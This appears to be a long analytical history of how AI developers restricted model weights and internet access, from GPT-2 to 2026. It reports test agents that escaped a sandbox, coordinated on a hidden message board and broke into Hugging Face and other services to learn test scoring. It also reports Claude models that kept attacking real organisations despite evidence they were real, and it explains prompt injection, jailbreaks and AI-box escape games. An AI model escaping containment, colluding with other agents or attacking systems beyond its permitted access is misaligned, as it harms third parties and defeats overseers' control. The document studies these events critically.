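A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't easily stop a customer from collecting a large number of the model's answers and training a rival model on them. Engineers call this distillation.

Selected-partner access usually works the same way, except that the company chooses who gets an account and may limit what they do with it. A research licence is riskier because the weights leave the company. Researchers promise not to pass them on, and the company has only that promise and the courts to rely on.

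In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, planning to release everything eventually. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) explains that the time between steps is for reducing risk, for instance by watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. The delay helps only if the developer is prepared to stop when the research finds serious harms, and if nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

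### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening sentence, it could often write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the trained model and published a much smaller version instead. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, such as fake news and spam.

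AI researchers normally shared their models, and OpenAI admitted that it was not sure its decision was right. The company began calling the arrangement a staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The table shows the four versions and their sizes in parameters (another word for weights). The last column shows how credible people found each version's text in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

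| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

In another Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and found that it could produce propaganda for all four positions.

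OpenAI also built a program that recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. The company had said in August that a working detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. If machines wrote 10 of every 1,000 articles, a detector that was wrong about 5 percent of the time on both kinds would catch nine or ten of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about 50 of the human-written ones. A detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time would wrongly flag about one.

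These results were not very reassuring, but OpenAI published the full model in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and it said that the small rise in credibility over the August version had made it more inclined to release the model. The credibility score had risen by 0.84 between the May version and the full model, but by only 0.19 since the August version. NASA's reviewers had reasoned similarly when they compared the shuttle's joints with what they had accepted the time before. OpenAI had a better excuse, since it could no longer withdraw the August model and only the last 0.19 was left to decide. Still, a developer who reasons this way can justify releasing a model of any size if each step is small enough.

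Others had meanwhile found GPT-2 easy to copy. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that an organization could train an equivalent in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for mistakes. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. That month two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, reported that neither student had worked on language models before and that the computing cost about $50,000. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and used computing provided by Google.

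### Whether the delay was worth having

Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the best tool for detecting text from one large language model was another. Howard, who co-founded the teaching organization fast.ai, had raised a similar worry in February, that a foreign government could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign while many of the people trying to expose it could not afford their own GPT-2. Some researchers called the affair a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better.

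Howard also saw an advantage in withholding the model. People who find a software flaw are expected to give others time to prepare before publishing the details, and he thought OpenAI had similarly given people at least a couple of months. A full-sized copy became public after about six months, and outside researchers used some of that time to measure threats that had been speculative.

Several organizations also followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2 model, and Grover's developers held back their larger versions. The Israeli company AI21 Labs limited its text generator to a size that others had already published. The simple race model from the start of this history would not have predicted this restraint, but these organizations gave up little, since hardly anyone was making money from language models in 2019.

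Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision as practice. He said the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them. Five years later, after co-founding Anthropic, he was more wary of this kind of reasoning, warning that it is "a big problem" to justify policy today with imagined future risks (quoted in Willison, 2024).

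*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access, but developers have mostly continued to choose their own testers.

### What rivals did about later restrictions

OpenAI did not plan to publish its next model, GPT-3, at all. The model was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI introduced an interface that let users access GPT-3 on the company's servers, and it began to charge for access. OpenAI said this arrangement would help pay for research and make misuse easier to stop. That September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying technology.

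Copying GPT-3 took much longer because the computing cost millions of dollars, so the restriction did delay an open version. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, worked for more than a year on a model about a ninth of the size and published it in February 2022. Meta offered researchers a full-sized equivalent in May, and BigScience, an international collaboration, published another, BLOOM, in July. Meta and BigScience both objected that a few companies were keeping such models from the researchers who needed to study them, so the restriction also gave people a reason to make an open version.

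Restrictions on image generators loosened faster. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. Stability AI, a British company, was also cautious at first with its rival model, Stable Diffusion, and offered it on a server before releasing the weights. But *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability AI published them officially in August, and about five weeks later OpenAI ended its waiting list. OpenAI credited better safety systems, which may well have improved, but a company worried about losing users would also have ended its waiting list then.

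In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, under a research licence. Within about a week someone had posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general use, including commercial use. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. This condition restricted access for a few of Meta's largest competitors but did not address misuse by anyone else.

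The table shows how soon the public could download the withheld model or something comparable.

| Model withheld | Weights that became public | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months |
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 months |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | LLaMA itself, March 2023 | About a week |

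GPT-3 stayed exclusive longest because it was the most expensive to copy, while LLaMA's files could be copied for free. The danger each model posed had little to do with how long it stayed exclusive.

OpenAI returned to open weights after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could download it and use it commercially. Within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

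Rivalry explains why OpenAI wanted to release the weights, but the company first tested how they could be misused. Its researchers retrained the larger model, as a malicious user might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This was better evidence than a record of the model refusing harmful requests, because it concerned what people could do once they had the weights.

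The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later compared several open models. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5 percent and DeepSeek's updated R1 from May 2025 scored 35.5 percent. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent, so the company was still withholding the weights of its most capable hacking model.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

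Keeping weights private protects a company's income as well as the public. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out technical details. A company's stated reason is therefore weak evidence of its motive, and what it gave up is more informative.

A company that keeps the weights but sells access to anyone gives up very little, and may earn more than it would by publishing. It gives up much more if it also refuses to sell access. Google held back its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 and 2022, even from most of its own products, and Iulia Turc, a former engineer there, said that her managers were genuinely worried about misuse. Google lost a head start as a result. After OpenAI's ChatGPT succeeded, Google put a version of LaMDA into its chatbot Bard, which it opened to the public in March 2023.

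Companies can also have commercial reasons for openness. Nvidia published the code for training its Megatron language model but not the trained model's weights. Publishing the code encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips. With the weights, they could have used Megatron without training a model themselves.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up revenue by deciding not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to roughly 50 organizations, many of which maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's written safety policy did not require these restrictions.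 The company could therefore lift them without changing the policy.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available but hoped to release other models in its class once it had better safeguards. Willison, an independent developer who was not among the partners, thought the danger was credible and that restricting access was a reasonable trade-off to give defenders more time.

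The program grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations and said that the first group had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. It also said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which no developer had yet built, as far as Anthropic knew.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. The two differed in their safeguards. When a user asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5, which it released only to approved users.

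How long the restriction lasted therefore depends on which version is counted. Nine weeks after Anthropic announced that a model of this class was too dangerous for general release, the public could use one with safeguards. The version with fewer safeguards was still restricted seven months after the announcement. In November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations had to apply for Mythos 5.2 through programs for security and life science work, or get access through a security product for large customers. Anthropic did not publish the weights of any of these models.

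The two June announcements are hard to reconcile unless the safeguards were nearly ready on June 2 and Anthropic was waiting for the last tests, which is possible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its own staff, outside companies and the American and British governments attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. So Anthropic replaced one precaution with another aimed at the same danger, and tested the new one first. It also had commercial reasons to hurry. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

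On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, and replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

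The order did not cover every version. Some early testers, including the network company Cisco, kept Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). For a few weeks, the government decided who could use the most capable models, a decision the companies had previously made themselves.

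Selected access also lets a company choose who examines its work. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as a first for Anthropic's models. Under a neutral board like the one proposed in 2021, the company would not have made that choice.

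### How soon others caught up

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within about two months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which the public could use by the time of the June order. Both solved nearly all of the institute's longest single exercises, which would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview was stronger at long attacks on simulated company networks. It completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and completed a second attack, which no earlier model had managed, in three of ten. These networks had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence of how either model would perform against a well-guarded company.

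By July, four publicly available closed models had completed the 32-step attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Their developers could still monitor users and block requests. The Chinese company Moonshot was about to give up that control over a somewhat weaker model, Kimi K3, which it had announced on July 16 with a promise to release the weights by July 27.

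The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in between and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, it reached step 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot released the weights as promised, under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. The licence will do little to deter criminals, though it may deter companies.

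AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable by training Kimi K3 on its best answers. If he was right, Moonshot gained some of Fable's capability even though Anthropic had kept the weights secure, and this may help to explain why the gap shrank.

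Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before release, it removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were available. Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

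This precaution suits open weights better than refusal training does. A user who strips out a model's refusals regains whatever capabilities they blocked, whereas restoring the missing hacking skills requires finding suitable material and training the model again. A capable group could still do that extra work. The cut was also modest, since Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent on the same test, which means Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and published the rest.

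## Keeping AI systems off the internet

A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still connect the model to the internet. People who worried about advanced AI long assumed that its developers would keep it offline, at least until they understood it. By the end of 2025, the leading AI companies were selling models that could browse the web, fill in forms and write programs while connected to the internet.

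### The sealed box

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than humans so that people could study and use their output safely. The idea became known as the AI box. In its usual form, the AI runs on sealed hardware with one text channel to its makers, who release it only when they are convinced it is safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, thought the people talking to a contained AI were the weak point. In 2002 he tested this with a game in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not letting him out. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Justin Corwin, who approached people to play gatekeeper, ran 26 games and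 won many of them, according to the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers.

Yudkowsky wanted to answer people who said they could simply refuse to release the AI. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He also kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what worked. The rules gave one person sole power to release the AI, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree.

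Other writers doubted the box on more general grounds. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement for long, and cites a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If someone adds a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program, the combined program does harm only if the original finishes. A procedure that could identify every harmful program would therefore also reveal whether the original finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. The result does not rule out a safety proof for one particular program, and it does not address whether an engineer can physically disconnect a computer from the internet.

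Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, were more hopeful about partial barriers. They thought the existing proposals "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas). They sorted precautions by how burdensome they were, from keeping an off switch within easy reach to letting the AI answer only multiple-choice questions, and recommended several layers so that a single flaw would not let the system escape. They also warned that an AI that knows it is being tested may try to take over the test environment, which makes it risky to test whether an AI is dangerous. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) likewise treats containment as a tool for testing rather than a long-term solution.

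Even a perfect box would have a drawback, because an AI that cannot affect the world is "safe, but useless", according to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A careful group would also gain little by confining its AI if another group released one. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists reasons a group might release its AI, including competitive pressure and confidence that the AI is safe. Some researchers still thought an imperfect box was worth having because it might provide more time, but few were pressing companies to build one when the companies began connecting their models to the internet.

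### An expectation that no company had accepted

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023), a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, listed "Don't connect it to the internet" as part of the "conventional past wisdom" about powerful AI. He accused the industry of violating every rule on the list. But the rules came from theorists, and no major laboratory seems to have promised to keep its models offline.

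OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) comes closest to a promise. It says that language models "don't need unrestricted access to the internet" to help with research on making AI safe. This describes what the research requires but doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and the company had already trained a model with live web access. Connecting a model to the internet may have been unwise, but it did not break a pledge. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, had voted on a statement that NIH then turned into rules.

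In 2021, OpenAI researchers had accepted the weaker principle that a more capable model should need stronger evidence of safety before it gets web access.

### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages as references. It used the live web during training and afterwards. In 56 percent of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser.

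Nakano and colleagues gave the example of a model that could fill in web forms and might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer. If it happened to do this during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the training would probably reinforce the behavior. They judged the risk from WebGPT "very low" because the model could not fill in forms and seemed far too weak to get around that limit. For stronger models, they wanted a higher burden of proof, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was working on internal safeguards.

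Both reasons were good ones in 2021. The researchers used no reinforcement learning in the models for their main evaluation, because it added little once a model could write many answers and submit the best one. Some safety researchers nevertheless objected to the precedent. Defenders replied that a model able to do serious harm with a browser could probably do it without one, and that people could learn from a weak model's mistakes with little harm done.

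The researchers discussed how a model with live web access might affect the web, but not the risk that web content could manipulate the model. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, notes that WebGPT had no defense against goal hijacking. In the usual form of this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page follows them as though its user had typed them. The attack does not require the model to be especially capable or to be trying to escape.

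Meta and Google were doing similar research. VentureBeat's *Language models that can search the web hold promise* mentions Meta's BlenderBot 2.0, which came out about five months before OpenAI's WebGPT, and Google's LaMDA, which checked its statements by searching the web. None of these was yet an important product.

### Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins

On February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced its chatbot Bard, Microsoft brought web-connected chat to a mass audience with Bing Chat, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Within days, some users were getting hostile or manipulative replies. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model. It kept the web connection but limited each conversation to five turns, and it started raising that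 limit within a week.

OpenAI followed on March 23, two days after Google opened Bard to the public. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a browsing tool, a tool for running code, and connections to outside companies such as Expedia and Instacart. OpenAI acknowledged "significant new risks". Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, carry out prompt injection and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behavior and would start with a small group of users.

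The browsing tool could send only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and could not submit forms. By convention, GET requests change nothing on a website, but on some badly designed sites they can delete files. In his 2002 rules, Yudkowsky had given a connection limited to GET requests as an example of something a superhuman AI could obviously use to escape. GPT-4 was not superhuman, and OpenAI's tests had suggested that it probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. The limit was a reasonable precaution for GPT-4, but it would give less protection with each stronger model.

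The outside plugins also weakened the limit, since OpenAI expected them to do things like book flights and order food. Iqbal's *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins* found that the company placed only "modest restrictions" on them and had "a frail review process". Other developers could connect the models to the internet without plugins. A week after the announcement, an independent programmer published AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it search the web. Once OpenAI sold programmers access to a model, it no longer fully controlled whether the model stayed offline.

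OpenAI said users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched, and The Decoder quotes Sam Altman calling them "very experimental" but "a heavily requested feature". ChatGPT's built-in knowledge ended in September 2021, so without internet access it could not discuss the previous year's news. OpenAI temporarily withdrew browsing in mid-2023, but according to Fortune (2023) it did so because the tool was getting around paywalls and privacy settings. The company restored browsing for paying customers that autumn.

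### Agents that operate a computer

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could look at a computer screen, move the cursor and type, so unlike WebGPT it could fill in forms. For safety reasons, the company had kept the model off the internet while training it to use computers. Anthropic said that the model still needed only the basic safeguards in its safety policy, and that it was better to release the ability now and learn from problems while the stakes were low. It advised customers to run Claude on an isolated virtual machine and limit it to approved websites, but left the decision to them.

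That December, Google demonstrated a browsing agent called Project Mariner. Six weeks later, OpenAI released its own agent, Operator, to subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers, asked for approval before steps such as placing an order, and refused some tasks, including bank transfers. On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to watch it work.

A user who reads each approval request can stop a mistaken purchase. User approval protects much less against a hidden instruction that makes a harmful step look routine, and even less against a capable model that searches for ways around its limits.

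### Browsers and coding agents

Agents then began working in people's own browsers, where they could act on accounts the user was already logged in to. In August 2025 Anthropic offered a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers. In its tests, prompt injection attacks had succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new defenses and 11.2 percent with them. At the lower rate, at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed about 70 percent of the time. In November Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1 percent for a newer model on a different test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. It opened the extension to all paying customers in December.

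OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October, less than three weeks after its rival Perplexity had made a similar one free. Atlas's agent could not download files or use other programs on the computer. OpenAI decided that partial defenses were good enough, even though its head of information security called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" at the launch.

OpenAI loosened the internet restriction on its coding agent, Codex, eighteen days after launch. When Codex launched on May 16, 2025, it had no internet access while it worked on a task. Google opened a competing agent, Jules, to the public four days later. On June 3, OpenAI let users turn on internet access, with a warning about prompt injection and leaks of private code. Access stayed off by default, and users could restrict it to chosen sites. Eighteen days is too short to learn much about a hazard, though OpenAI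 may have planned the change from the start.

The code tool inside ChatGPT stayed much closer to its original design. In 2023 OpenAI blocked programs running in the tool from accessing the internet, which it called "the right initial tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found in January 2026 that these programs still could not make general outbound connections to the internet. They could install additional software through internal servers that OpenAI curated, and a separate tool could fetch files from some public addresses.

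### Weak models or strong demand

Almost every step came close to a rival's release.

| Release | What it added | Rival release nearby |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, December 2021 | Searching and following links | BlenderBot 2.0, July 2021 |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Web search in a mass-market chatbot | Bard, announced the day before |
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | Browsing and outside services | Bard, opened two days before |
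| Operator, January 2025 | Filling in forms and placing orders | Project Mariner, six weeks before |
| Codex internet access, June 2025 | Web access for a coding agent | Jules, opened two weeks before |
| Atlas, October 2025 | An agent in the user's own browser | Perplexity's Comet, made free 19 days before |

The dates are only limited evidence that competition drove these changes, because AI companies release so many products that almost any launch will fall close to a rival's. Customer demand would also have given a company with no competitors a reason to want its chatbot to know the news, and OpenAI built WebGPT before it had a chatbot to sell. Competition probably affected the speed of these changes more than their direction.

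The argument from low capability is convincing for WebGPT. The researchers made it openly, it concerned the precaution in question, and nothing in GPT-3's record contradicted it. It explains the later steps less well, because the models became much more capable while their access widened. Developers produced more evidence, including the tests of GPT-4 and the measured rates of prompt injection. But OpenAI had never said how much evidence a stronger model would need, so nobody could show that the evidence was insufficient.

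Most of this evidence also concerned attacks by outsiders and mistakes that a user might catch. The box was meant to contain a model that would try to escape, and developers relied mainly on their models being unable or disinclined to escape. That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-3, but it was less reasonable by July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test sandbox.

OpenAI may have kept the restrictions on ChatGPT's code sandbox because they gave few users a reason to leave for a competitor. Users could get current information from the browsing tool and extra software from OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI also had its own reason not to open the sandbox fully, since doing so would have let anyone with an account launch attacks from its computers.

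## The AI test breaches of 2026 and the return to isolation

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could break into software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, to measure their full capabilities. For many of the tasks it had also turned off internet access and communication between agents. Preventing harm therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, which failed at least twice before the agents attacked another company.

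### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training, when an agent left a note on a shared internal service on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. An internal team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May.

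On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the shared service, and on June 27 on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. By July 4 the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The rebuild unintentionally wiped the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests. The response leaders did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered, so they repaired the service without recognizing that containment had failed.

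By July 8 the agents were online again and had a new message board. Many of them were stuck. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some began searching other companies' systems for help. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, ran programs on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

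METR, an independent evaluator that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and refused to take part. Many agents were pointlessly trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

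Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI got its first useful alert on July 19, eleven days after its agents had regained internet access, and connected the agents to the attack the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

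OpenAI already had monitors that would probably have caught the agents much sooner. They read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and the company used them on many training runs and most internal coding agents, which it considered riskier than these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

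### Whether OpenAI had grown used to the warnings

These events look a lot like the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI rebuilt the service that had failed and ran the tests again, much as NASA fixed the part that had failed by adding putty and then flew again.

But the shuttle's engineers knew the history of the joints, and reviewers discussed it before each flight. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July crash did not know what another team had seen in May, so they could not have come to accept it. Six weeks is also a short time to form a habit. OpenAI blames weak escalation of early warnings, which fits most of these facts better than gradual acceptance does.

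The June 27 decision is the most likely example of normalization, because the on-call staff let the evaluation run when they could have stopped it. How strong an example it is depends on what they knew about the earlier breaches. Familiarity with harmless cheating may also have made them complacent. Researchers have watched AI systems cheat on tests for at least a decade, usually in harmless ways, such as looking up an answer. An engineer who had seen hundreds of these shortcuts might reasonably, but wrongly, have assumed this was another.

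OpenAI responded with clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, which teams must act on it, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

### The first pause and the August controls

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the pause and the new controls.

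OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any work that ran code written by a model. It added network barriers so that one compromised component would not be enough to give an agent internet access. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model could use tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had played a small part in the attack. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

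This amounted to a return to isolation, but OpenAI no longer assumed the isolation would hold. It had tested the old sandbox too, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI was adding a second kind of barrier to the first, much as biologists under the 1976 NIH Guidelines had used a weakened bacterium inside a sealed laboratory.

Some research resumed under the new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

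### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day when they saw signs of internet access. By the next day, they had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed.

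Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The models had therefore not escaped from a closed system. Anthropic found a fourth case in August that dated from January, so the mistake had gone unnoticed for about six months.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
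|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
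| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (the fourth case) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic could easily have missed these incidents. The first three involved only six of 141,006 runs. Before July the company generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Even the full search missed a set of transcripts, including those from January. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

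In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in the models' behavior. It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that Claude's statements had been weak evidence of what the model believed.

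Experiments had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. That decision turned out to be partly luck, since the model kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model favors evidence that justifies what it is already doing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

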